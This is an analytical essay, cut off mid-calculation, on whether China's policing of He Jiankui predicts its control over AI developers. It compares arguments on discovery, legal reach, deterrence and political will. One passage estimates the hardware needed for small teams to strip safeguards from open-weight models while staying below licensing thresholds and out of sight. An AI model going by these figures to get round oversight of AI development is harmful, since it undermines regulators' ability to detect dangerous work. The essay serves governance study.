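# Whether China's policing of rogue biomedical researchers predicts control over AI developers

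## The gene-edited babies case and the AI developers it is compared with

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. Chinese regulations prohibited this. The authorities halted his research within days, and about a year later a court sent him to prison. He Jiankui is the best-known Chinese example of a rogue researcher, meaning a scientist who does work the authorities have forbidden or not approved. People who have looked into the case disagree about how well the label fits.

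The case is evidence about what the Chinese state can do to its own scientists. Beijing's record with disobedient biomedical researchers may therefore help show whether it could stop Chinese developers from doing some work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), if it decided to do so alone or under an agreement with other governments. However, AI developers need chips and engineers rather than the patients and births He Jiankui needed, and many of them have the state's support.

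### What He Jiankui did, and what happened to him

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reports provincial investigators' findings that he started the project in June 2016, raised the money himself, and assembled a team that included some people from overseas. The team used a fake ethics certificate to recruit eight couples in which the man carried HIV and the woman did not. HIV carriers may not use assisted reproduction in China, so other people took the blood tests in the volunteers' place. The experiments ran from March 2017 to November 2018.

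The team injected early embryos with CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen spot. The cell repairs the cut, often with small errors that can disable the gene. The team targeted CCR5, a gene for a receptor on white blood cells that HIV uses to enter them. Some Europeans carry a natural variant of CCR5 that gives them some resistance to the virus. Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, examined the data He Jiankui presented and found new mutations instead of that variant, with effects that nobody could predict from it. One twin, Lulu, still had one intact copy of the gene, while both copies had changed in the other twin, Nana. Wang and Yang, who do gene editing in China themselves, also saw no medical need for the editing, since fertility clinics can already help a man with HIV to father healthy children.

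The official reaction was quick. He Jiankui made his announcement at the start of the last week of November 2018. That same day, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning him, according to the bioethicists Renzong Qiu, Ruipeng Lei and Xiaomei Zhai in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, a 2019 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. By Tuesday the city and the province had begun a joint investigation. On Thursday, 29 November, a vice-minister of science and technology said that the ministry had ordered a halt to all scientific activity by the people involved, according to the National Health Commission's *Researcher who edited human gene suspended* (2018). The Guangdong investigators published their preliminary findings on 21 January 2019, and his university, SUSTech, dismissed him the same day, according to its *Southern University of Science and Technology Public Statement*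 (2019).

On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen convicted three people of illegal medical practice for their part in creating the first genetically edited humans. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) gives the sentences. He Jiankui got three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli, who worked at a medical institution in Guangdong, got two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou, who worked at another, got 18 months with a two-year reprieve and a fine of 500,000 yuan. All three pleaded guilty, and the court heard the case in private. The charge rested on the fact that none of them was qualified to practise as a doctor, which prosecutors stressed, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019).

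A third child was also born. Of the eight couples, one had dropped out and five had not conceived. The other two women were the twins' mother and one who was still pregnant when the investigators reported in January 2019. The public learned that she had given birth only because the verdict counted three babies. Futurism's *China confirms birth of third gene-edited baby* noted that the announcement did not give the child's sex or state of health.

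China then amended its criminal law, with effect from 1 March 2021, to make implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, as China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* (2020) reported. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) of new biomedical technologies, known as Order No. 818 and in force since 1 May 2026, requires hospitals to put such research through ethics review and register it with the national health authorities.

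As recently as November 2026, the authorities fired two researchers over a gene-editing trial in which a child died, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). But the state went furthest against an individual in the He case, and a comparison with AI has to start there.

### Three kinds of AI developer

Chinese AI developers range from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which Caixin Global's *China’s tech sector catches AI funding fever* (2026) valued at roughly $600 billion, to a few people with a rented server. What the state could do about each developer depends a good deal on what that developer cannot work without, so it makes sense to sort them by their needs.

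The first group of AI developers consists of the large companies and well-funded laboratories that train frontier models from scratch. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance and Tencent also build their own. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are younger and much smaller, but Caixin Global put their valuations at about $44 billion and $20 billion, respectively, in May 2026.

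Chinese AI developers need a great deal of money. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the year before. Alibaba alone invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March, much of it in cloud computing and data centres, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026). Even these companies now seek outside funding. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026) lists a share sale of $10.19 billion by Alibaba, a loan of $29.6 billion to ByteDance and a DeepSeek funding round of at least $11.9 billion. This still may not be enough. Stan quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

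Most of that money goes into compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. The US government bars the best American chips from mainland China, and the Chinese substitutes are weaker. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that practitioners at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leaders. Chinese companies have therefore relied largely on Nvidia hardware in other countries for frontier training, which they reach through offshore partners.

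In November 2026 the US government moved against that too. A supplier of American chips to a data centre abroad now needs an export licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the summary in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Moonshot has warned that losing overseas compute could stretch the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. Both reports are in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). (For a sense of proportion, 30 billion yuan is ten thousand times the fine that the court imposed on He Jiankui.)

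The location of the chips matters for the comparison because a government can most easily cut off hardware on its own soil. Much of the hardware behind China's best models has been abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. If the American rule pushes training back onto Huawei chips in Chinese data centres, Beijing will probably gain more physical control over its developers, an effect Washington presumably did not intend. AsiaOne's sources concede that Chinese chip factories cannot keep up with demand, which limits how fast this can happen.

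Training a frontier model also takes specialists who can prepare the data, design the training run and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. A laboratory that does this typically employs hundreds of them. Using Chinese chips adds to the work because engineers have to adapt models to them, a burden that Graylin and colleagues single out. A project of that size is hard to run privately on the side, as He Jiankui ran his.

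Many of these companies are also favoured firms, meaning that a central or local government supports them with money, contracts, chips or political backing because they serve its goals. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. The government and these companies influence each other. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance raised its planned 2026 investment by at least a quarter and gave domestic chips a larger share of it, partly to heed Beijing's call.

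Start-ups with foreign ties are in a different position. The standard example is Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Its founders started it in China and later moved it to Singapore. Meta made an offer for it, and by the summer of 2026 Tencent was reportedly buying it for more, according to Graylin and colleagues. A company like this doesn't need a giant cluster of chips, because it can build its product on models that others have trained. It can pay for access to a model or rent enough compute to run an open one. It mainly needs a small number of very good engineers and investors' money to pay them.

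These start-ups are different because their investors, customers or headquarters may be outside China. Central and local governments have been asking start-ups for equity, and Graylin and colleagues found that firms with plans abroad often resist, because a state shareholder can become a liability in foreign markets. In theory, such a firm has less to lose than Alibaba does if it displeases Beijing. But its founders may still have Chinese passports and families and colleagues in China, so Beijing may still be able to put pressure on the firm.

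The remaining developers are small teams that modify a frontier model published by a large laboratory instead of training their own. They can do this because several leading Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can copy, run and modify. DeepSeek intends to keep releasing them, according to Graylin and colleagues. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits open models with making AI cheap enough to spread through Chinese factories and logistics networks. Small groups with unusual aims can use these models just as cheaply.

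By rough arithmetic, they need little hardware and few people to modify even a very large model. A model with a trillion parameters fills 500 gigabytes if each is stored in half a byte, a common form of compression. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them (640 gigabytes) can hold the model. A light modification, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, takes perhaps a few such servers, which a team can rent, and two or three competent engineers. Retraining every parameter takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter by the usual rule of thumb, or 16,000 gigabytes in all, which means about 200 chips. That is still well under the 750-chip level at which the American licensing rule begins to apply.

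This third kind is the closest counterpart to a lone biomedical researcher, and not only because of its size. CRISPR was public knowledge when He Jiankui used it. Wang and Yang describe some of his laboratory steps as very routine, and they add that he wasn't active in China's gene-editing community and had published nothing notable in the field. He took a technique that others had developed and used it in a way they had refused to. A small team that downloads a published model and removes its safeguards would be doing much the same.

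The comparison has limits. He Jiankui needed embryos, eight couples and colleagues in medical institutions, and his experiment produced children whom someone would have to care for. A team modifying an AI model needs no human subjects or hospitals. But it does need a large laboratory to have published something worth modifying, so controlling small teams may partly depend on controlling what big companies release.

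### "Unsanctioned" work and the three steps of enforcement

Unsanctioned frontier AI work is the training, modification or release of a frontier model against a state prohibition or without a required approval. The term does not refer to American sanctions, which also come up in this story. It is now fairly easy to say which medical work is unsanctioned in this sense. This is harder for AI because China has no national AI law specifying which models developers may not build, though the term can still cover a few different situations.

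The plainest case of unsanctioned AI work is launching a public service without the required filing. Chinese regulators, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), require a registration and a safety assessment before a company offers certain AI services to the public. These requirements do not apply to a model that its maker trains and keeps in-house. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators focused on information security and political content, with much less attention to catastrophic misuse or to AI systems escaping human control. The assessment is therefore not mainly a search for the dangers that worry AI safety researchers.

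A developer could also defy a direct order. Chinese ministries do not need an AI law to order a particular company to stop something, and they may be moving towards such orders. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meetings with large technology companies about restricting foreign access to the best ones. If such restrictions became a binding order, a laboratory that published its model's parameters anyway would be doing unsanctioned work. Graylin and colleagues report that the heads of Chinese laboratories say they have so far felt no pressure to close their models. They admit that they can't tell whether the laboratories haven't been told about the plan or the plan is narrower than it sounds.

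Another situation involves a prohibition that does not exist yet, such as a ban on training above a certain scale. People usually have this situation in mind when they ask whether China could restrain its developers, and it is the only one with no enforcement history.

The definition excludes work that officials would dislike but that no rule or order covers, because such work would not be evidence of weak enforcement if it went ahead.

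The He case is a reason not to make too much of the missing AI statute, because the law on medicine had a similar gap when he made his announcement. The Library of Congress (2018) concluded that China prohibited the use of edited embryos to make babies, but that the ethics guidelines carried no penalties and the criminal law contained no specific offence. It also found that a medical institution that broke the rules on assisted reproduction faced a fine of at most 30,000 yuan. Thirteen months after the announcement, He was nevertheless sentenced to prison, because prosecutors had found a related offence that fitted his conduct. It is less clear that they would find one as readily for a programmer.

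To stop unsanctioned work, a state has to get through three steps of enforcement. It must find the violation in time, meaning before the harm is done. It must decide to act on what it has found. Then it has to make the order stick, so that the work really ends and does not resume under another name or in another country. Each step depends on the one before, and the chance of stopping a given project is the product of the three:

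P(stopped) = P(found in time) × P(state acts, given that it found out) × P(order holds, given that the state acted)

A state that finds 30% of violations in time, acts on 95% of those it finds, and succeeds in 95% of the cases where it acts would stop about 27% of all violations (0.30 × 0.95 × 0.95). Harsher sentences would barely change that figure unless they deterred people from trying.

The dates in the He case show why it helps to consider the steps separately. The experiments on volunteers ran for some 20 months, and on the public record the state did nothing to stop them before the twins' birth. The state suspended the research about three days after the announcement, and he was out of his job after eight weeks and convicted after 13 months. That response looks formidable if judged only from the announcement onward, but it came too late to prevent the births.

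Suppose someone has already estimated how likely China is to succeed at each of the three steps with one kind of AI developer. The question is whether the state's record at the same step in medicine should raise or lower that estimate, and by how much. The answer may differ between steps, and between developers as different as Alibaba and three engineers with a rented server.

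## Four answers to whether the record carries over

People disagree about whether China's record of policing biomedical researchers should raise or lower expectations of its control over AI developers, or change them at all. One view is that a state willing to jail He Jiankui will also rein in reckless AI developers. Another is that his case shows the state reacts late and clumsily. There are also two reasons to set the record aside. AI companies have money and government backing that He lacked, which may make them harder to stop, but they also depend on large data centers, which may make them easier to stop.

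Only the pessimistic argument starts from the He Jiankui case. The others come from writing on cloning, technology regulation or chips, so applying them to his case requires an extra premise or two.

### A state that jailed He Jiankui will stop reckless AI developers too

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, comes closest to this position. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people in every way. When an interviewer in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) asked whether regulation was still possible, Tegmark said "We've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before" and gave the example of human cloning. He said someone could have made a lot of money from cloning, but after much discussion in the 1970s, scientists and the public found it disgusting and feared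 losing control over the human species. The stigma came first, and bans followed.

That point is about what people in general can decide to give up and doesn't rely on Chinese courts. For China, Tegmark argues from the rulers' self-interest. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that the Communist Party had cracked down on its technology companies more than the US government had on American ones because it wants to stay in control and is terrified that some Chinese company will build a superintelligence and overthrow it. Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024) reports that he similarly told CNBC that smarter-than-human AI could loosen the Party's hold on the country.

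Tegmark went further in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball. He said he was quite confident that Chinese officials watch DeepSeek and other AI companies much more closely than the US government watches its own, and that they have "both the ability and the willingness" to stop anything that might make them lose control. He supported this with a story he had heard from Elon Musk, who said he told senior Party officials in the spring of 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country in their place. In the story, the officials looked glum, and within a month or so China issued its first AI regulations.

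Musk may have worried the officials in that story, but he did not start Chinese AI regulation. China had regulated recommendation algorithms in late 2021 and deepfakes by early 2023, according to *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark thinks self-interest would be enough to make governments restrain their own AI companies, and he expects them to coordinate with each other afterwards. His reason is that the United States, China and nearly every other country adopted safety standards for products such as medicines and aircraft for their own benefit, not as a favour to each other. For extremely dangerous technology, such as bioengineering that could cause a pandemic, he would apply the standards to development as well as release.

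If we put He Jiankui's case where Tegmark puts cloning, the argument goes like this:

1. The Chinese state halted He Jiankui's work within days of his announcement, jailed him, and then closed the gap in its criminal law.
2. It did this because its leaders prize control and will not let a scientist take a decision of that size without them.
3. An AI system that nobody could control would threaten those leaders far more directly than three edited babies did.
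4. The state watches its AI companies closely and has the power to stop them.
5. Therefore, it will stop reckless AI developers at least as firmly as it stopped He Jiankui.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. If China's leaders punished He Jiankui because they prize control, the same motive applies more strongly to AI. But if they punished him because the rest of the world was appalled, his case is evidence only of how they treat work that provokes such a reaction, and an AI company could do something quite dangerous without provoking one.

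Even if all the premises hold, Tegmark's conclusion applies only to AI that could overthrow the Party. A laboratory that publishes a model's parameters against orders has also done unsanctioned work, but this gives Beijing no reason to fear for the regime.

Ball's reply to Tegmark also matters here, although it concerned American law. Tegmark wanted something like the US drug regulator for AI, and Ball thought the analogy was poor. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology like the computer or the internet, and thinks many of its effects will emerge only as society adapts to it, so officials can't test for them beforehand as they test a drug. If he is right, a state that is good at policing medicine may not know what to look for in AI.

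### The same case shows that the state reacts late and badly

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the think tank Center for a New American Security, drew the opposite lesson from He Jiankui. They argue that AI accidents are a greater danger in China than anywhere else because the country has lax attitudes to technological hazards and chronically mismanages crises. They cite He Jiankui as an example of those attitudes. By their account, he expected praise in China and at first received it, and the government turned on him only after outrage abroad. He returned to research after prison, and new Chinese legislation left loopholes for similar experiments.

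Drexel has kept to this reading. In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*, published in The New Atlantis, he adds that the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, at first hailed the experiment as a "splendid triumph". Although 122 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui on the day of his announcement, the newspaper's praise makes it harder to believe that the leadership was against him from the start.

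The broader theory is about what Drexel and Kelley call disaster amnesia. It has these steps:

1. Chinese authorities suppress news of disasters to protect the government from criticism, so the public can't demand change and officials don't have to learn.
2. People who rarely answer for their mistakes take more risks, and the public stays unusually optimistic about new technology.
3. Officials who fear for their careers hide bad news from their superiors, so the leaders hear of a problem late.
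4. When a scandal does become public, the authorities find scapegoats and announce reforms, which make little difference to safety.
5. AI developers work under the same officials and the same censorship, with even more pressure to move fast.
6. Therefore, China will probably discover dangerous AI work late and handle it badly.

As evidence of optimism, they cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. For the fourth premise, they cite toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and the Wenzhou train collision in 2011.

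Their evidence on hidden bad news comes mostly from public health. In the 1990s at least a million people in China caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed the evidence for years. Many of those officials were later promoted. The government also covered up SARS for about four months in 2002 and 2003. It then spent $850 million on systems to prevent a repeat, but still lost critical weeks at the start of COVID-19.

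These cases make the argument less dependent on one scientist, which is a real advantage over the optimistic reading.

In the health scandals, officials hid what they knew, whereas He Jiankui, according to investigators, hid his work from officials. These problems call for different remedies, and a government could get better at preventing one but not the other.

The third premise therefore matters most. Drexel and Kelley's argument holds only if the late discovery resulted from the political system, which AI developers share, rather than from one man's skill at deception. Applying their argument to control also takes a further step, because they worry mainly about engineers who cause accidents by mistake and may not be breaking any rule.

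In *Promethean Rivalry*, a later and longer study, Drexel is more explicit that the problem is China's poor safety culture rather than its rules. He thinks this culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk, despite the government's regulations. He would rather see the United States outcompete China than pursue limited safety agreements with it. Tegmark would have Washington rely on Beijing's self-interest, so a good deal of policy depends on which of them is right about the Chinese state.

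### AI companies are harder to stop than a lone scientist

Zhang, who studies how China regulates its technology companies, argues that the Chinese government has no strong commitment to regulating AI strictly because it has so many interests in the industry's success. Besides regulating AI, it sets the industry's development policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, such as facial recognition systems. American restrictions on chip exports further weaken its incentive to regulate strictly by intensifying the rivalry between the two countries. The economic slump that began in 2023 also weakened that incentive, as officials turned to reviving growth.

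Zhang reads many of China's AI rules as signals. She borrows from the legal theorist Richard McAdams the idea that laws have expressive power, meaning that they influence people by informing and coordinating them as well as by threatening punishment. On her reading, the 2023 measures on generative AI gave the Chinese public little protection but signaled to companies, investors and local governments that Beijing wanted the industry to grow.

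She thinks the state is lenient about only some harms. In April 2018, ByteDance's news app Toutiao temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores because of inappropriate content, and the authorities made the company add human oversight to its algorithms. By February 2023 they had also told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. In her view, fear of losing control over public discussion has driven much of China's AI regulation. The leniency applies to other harms, such as job losses and breaches of privacy, which had not yet become a serious threat to social and political stability when she wrote.

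The comparison with medicine needs one premise about He Jiankui, and the rest is Zhang's:

1. By the official account He Jiankui raised his own money, so the state lost little by punishing him.
2. The state has invested heavily in its AI companies and needs them for growth and for its rivalry with the United States.
3. A government is slow to act against companies whose success it needs, unless they threaten its stability.
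4. The harms from AI have not yet done that.
5. Therefore, the punishment of He Jiankui is little evidence that the state would stop an AI company.

The argument here depends mostly on the third premise, especially its exception. Tegmark could accept everything else on the list and reply that superintelligence is the sort of threat that would make the leaders act. But they may act too late. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* summarizes her article, including her warning that by the time top policymakers see the full impact of AI's harms, it may be too late to reverse them. So even if Tegmark is right about what the leaders want, he could be wrong about whether they act in time.

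This argument fits Alibaba and DeepSeek but hardly applies to three engineers who strip the safeguards from a published model, because no ministry has invested in them. The He case may still be a reasonable guide to whether the state would act against such a team, though not to whether it would notice them.

### AI companies are easier to stop than a lone scientist

No single author makes this argument about China and He Jiankui, but its two main parts are familiar. One comes from compute governance, the idea of regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Speaking to Albergotti, Tegmark compared this to controlling nuclear weapons by limiting access to plutonium and enriched uranium. He said that few companies make the hardware for the largest AI systems, and that the sites housing it use megawatts of power and are visible from space. He suggested starting with checks on the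 big buyers. The podcast Clearer Thinking lists other possible ways to buy time, including tracking individual chips, setting thresholds for training runs and inspecting data centres.

The other part concerns the Chinese state's power over companies. Between 2020 and 2022 the authorities carried out a sweeping crackdown on technology firms, and Zhang writes that they brought cases and imposed penalties with unprecedented speed. American and European regulators moved much more slowly because they often have to wait for legislation and answer to courts. After Zhang wrote *High Wire*, a book on how Beijing regulates big technology firms, The Wire China interviewed her about what the crackdown means for AI companies.

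Put together, they give this argument:

1. Training a frontier model is so large an undertaking that only a few Chinese companies can do it.
2. The state can easily find out who those companies are and where their data centres stand.
3. It can put pressure on them quickly, without waiting for a new law.
4. He Jiankui's project was small enough to keep secret.
5. Therefore, the state's failure to notice him is little evidence that it would miss a frontier training run.

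The argument depends on its first premise, which holds for only some of the work in question. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so the eight in a small team's server draw 5.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric kettles. A full retraining might take 200 chips, which draw 140 kilowatts before cooling, and nobody will spot a load that small from space. Beijing also cannot simply switch off the data centres that Chinese companies use abroad.

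Tegmark himself doubts that the hardware requirement will last. He told Albergotti that the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, proves that comparable intelligence does not need much power. He expects AI systems to find ways to run on less hardware, and he compared smaller, more efficient models to suitcase-sized nuclear bombs.

Zhang found that the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 unnerved investors and discouraged new consumer technology businesses. That experience may make the government hesitate to do the same to AI, even though it has the power to.

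### Where the four answers part

Some of these answers are compatible. China might discover violations late and then punish them severely, which would make Drexel and Kelley right about the first step of enforcement and Tegmark right about the other two. Or China might have great power over its AI companies but little desire to use it, which would fit both Zhang's view and the argument from compute.

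The distinction matters even when the overall chance of stopping a project is the same. Suppose one country finds 20% of violations and acts on 95% of those, while another finds 95% and acts on 20%. If their orders hold equally often, they stop the same share. Better inspections would help a lot in the first country but do almost nothing in the second, because its government already knows about most violations and lets them go.

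The real disagreements are about four things:

1. Discovery. Would the state learn of forbidden AI work before the harm is done? Tegmark relies on close surveillance of companies, and the compute argument on the size of data centres. Drexel and Kelley expect bad news to travel slowly, whatever officials could in principle see. The most useful evidence would be violations that the authorities found for themselves, before a journalist, a foreign scientist or the offender made them public.

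2. Legal reach. Does the state need a law that forbids the particular act, or can it find another charge, as it did with He Jiankui? An optimist can point to the criminal offence that China created afterwards, while Drexel and Kelley point to the loopholes that remained. For AI, Zhang doubts that the existing rules do much to protect the public. The compute argument makes the wording of the law less important, since officials can put pressure on a company without a specific offence.

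3. Deterrence. Does punishing one person change what others do? The optimistic reading gains a lot if it does, because then the state needn't catch everyone. Drexel and Kelley think that China's punishments after scandals have mostly produced scapegoats and left habits as they were. It is also unclear whether a prison sentence for a scientist means much to a company, which can't go to prison, or to an engineer who expects the company to protect them.

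4. Political will. Would the leaders act against a company they favour? Tegmark thinks so, because he distinguishes between two races with the United States. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins with AI tools it can control. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, and he thinks the Party has no interest in winning that. Zhang's argument suggests that officials will find it hard to treat the two separately while the same companies are running in both. The compute argument doesn't help here, since it concerns what the state could do. Cases in which Beijing stopped a favoured company at real cost to itself, without a public scandal to force its hand, would count for more than anything that happened to He Jiankui.

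## How much a few enforcement cases can show

Using China's treatment of He Jiankui to predict its control over DeepSeek is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes such an argument as taking two things that are alike in some known respects and concluding that the second also has a further feature of the first, or a similar one. Here the two things are China's policing of biomedical researchers and its policing of AI developers. The further feature might be that the state misses violations, or that it punishes violators once they are exposed.

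### When an analogy holds

Medicine and AI in China have the same ruling party, courts and censors, and both have plenty of ambitious researchers. But an analogy can't be judged by counting similarities, because some have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an absurd example. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but we can't infer from this where to find lines of equal length.

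The encyclopedia favours two conditions from the philosopher Paul Bartha. In the case we know, the shared features must be clearly connected to the result. The new case must also have no critical difference, meaning that it isn't known to lack anything the result depended on. Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon meets both conditions. He saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and he knew that mountains on Earth catch the sun in that way. The moon differs from the Earth in many ways, but his argument depended only on light and shadow working the same way in both places.

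The ministry's order halted He Jiankui's research three days after his announcement. It may have worked because his university had to obey. If so, a similar order should work on any developer whose employer has to obey the ministry, which probably includes most engineers at Alibaba. But the ministry may have acted so fast because nobody in the government had anything to lose by stopping him. If that is the reason, the analogy fails however many other features the two cases share, because some officials would have something to lose by stopping work at Alibaba.

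An analogy is also easier to defend when its conclusion is modest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and finds that people use the comparison in several ways. Copying a policy from one field to the other requires the two to be closely alike, whereas a warning about what failed requires much less similarity. The pessimistic claim here, that another determined person might get past Chinese regulators as one did before, is therefore a little easier to defend than the claim that the state will stop the next one.

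### What He Jiankui is a case of

One event can belong to several classes of events, and what we can learn from it depends on which class we put it in. The political scientist Jack Levy (2008) notes in *Case Studies* that the Cuban missile crisis can serve as an example of coercive diplomacy, crisis management or several other things. Similarly, He Jiankui's case could be an example of a Chinese scientist breaking the rules, a scandal that embarrassed Beijing abroad, or an outsider with private money. The state may have been firm in most cases of one kind and few of another.

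Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. An expert who says there is an 80% chance that China would stop a reckless laboratory can't escape the problem by calling the figure a personal judgment.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024) suggests choosing the comparison according to the kind of AI. Rules like those for nuclear technology may suit AI that requires substantial resources and physical assets a government can monitor. Rules like those for genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but possibly very dangerous. On this view, He Jiankui's case resembles that of a small team modifying an open-weight model and has little bearing on a giant training run.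 That seems right for predicting whether officials would discover a project, which depends on its size and visibility. It is less clearly right for predicting punishment, which may depend more on whether officials want the developer to succeed.

Choosing the comparison cases by their outcome would bias the result. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that governments can set limits on AI as they have for nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction and the bioengineering of humans. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a forecast about AI that matches people in all areas, lists human cloning and germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) among the precedents for holding a technology back. It dates the restraint on germline editing to about 2017, the year He Jiankui began his experiments on volunteers. Vermeer, however, counts the gene-edited babies as a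 failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the experiments and did not stop him.

A list of technologies that people restrained shows that restraint is possible, but not how often it fails, because the list leaves out the failures. Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* how badly this kind of selection can mislead. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico) and concluded that tight control of workers, which all five shared, helped them grow. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Likewise, anyone who wants to know whether China punishes rogue researchers should also look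 for those it left alone.

### One violation that the authorities missed

Choosing the right comparison group doesn't settle how much one or two cases should change anyone's mind. The calculations below use illustrative figures, not estimates of China's actual performance.

Suppose we don't know whether China's system for finding forbidden work is strong or weak. A strong system would find 90% of violations before they did harm, and a weak one would find 30%. We consider the two equally likely. Then we learn of one violation that the authorities missed. A strong system misses 10% of violations and a weak one misses 70%, so:

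P(strong, given the miss) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

This one case moves the two probabilities from 50% each to 12.5% and 87.5%, and lowers our estimate of the chance that the authorities will find the next violation in time from 60% to 37.5%. That is a large change, and it favours Drexel and Kelley, who expect the Chinese state to discover problems late.

The result depends on how hard the violation was to find. Levy's Sinatra inference, named after the song about New York, is that whoever succeeds in the hardest place can succeed anywhere. The inverse is that whoever fails in an easy place will probably fail elsewhere. If He Jiankui hid his work unusually well, though, even a strong system might have found only 40% of such projects, and a weak one 20%. The same miss would then lower the probability that the system is strong only from 50% to 43%.

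The calculation also has a selection problem, because it assumes we would have been just as likely to hear of the case if the authorities had caught it in time. We might not have, since a hospital committee that turns down an illegal trial doesn't publicize it, and a ministry that quietly tells an AI company to shelve a model may not either. Suppose all missed violations eventually become public but only one in ten of the early catches does. Out of 1,000 violations, the public would then know of 100 misses and 90 catches under the strong system, and 700 misses and 30 catches under the weak one. More than half of the known cases would be misses even under the strong system, so learning that one known case was a miss would leave a 35% chance that the system is strong, instead of 12.5%.

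Selection can also work the other way. Violators nobody exposes don't enter the record, and He Jiankui is in it partly because he announced his own work. If every early catch became public but only one miss in five did, the strong system would have 20 known misses and 900 known catches, and the weak one would have 140 and 300. A known miss would then be much stronger evidence of a weak system, and the probability that the system is strong would be only 6%.

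So after the same missed violation, the probability that the system is strong could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, depending on how often each kind of case becomes public. If both kinds become public equally often, the two distortions cancel and the probability is 12.5% again. Nobody knows the real rates for biomedical research in China, let alone for Chinese AI, where companies and officials both have reasons to keep quiet.

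For the same reason, a fall in the number of known violations would be hard to interpret. Bennett's *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* describes how international experts misread the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Reported cases dropped because frightened communities had chased health workers away and sick people were avoiding the clinics, but the experts thought the outbreak was under control. If fewer Chinese scientists are caught editing embryos now that it is a crime, the law may have deterred them, or they may be hiding their work. Surprise inspections of a random sample of fertility clinics would help to show which is true, unlike another trial of a single scientist.

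### One conviction

He Jiankui's punishment is evidence about a different step, namely whether the state acts once a violation is public. Let p be the share of exposed violators whom the state punishes. Suppose that before his case we had no idea what p was and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A state that punishes 80% of exposed violators was twice as likely to punish him as one that punishes 40%, so after his conviction each value of p gets a weight in proportion to p itself. The probability density is 2p, which gives:

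average value of p = 2/3

P(p is below x) = x²

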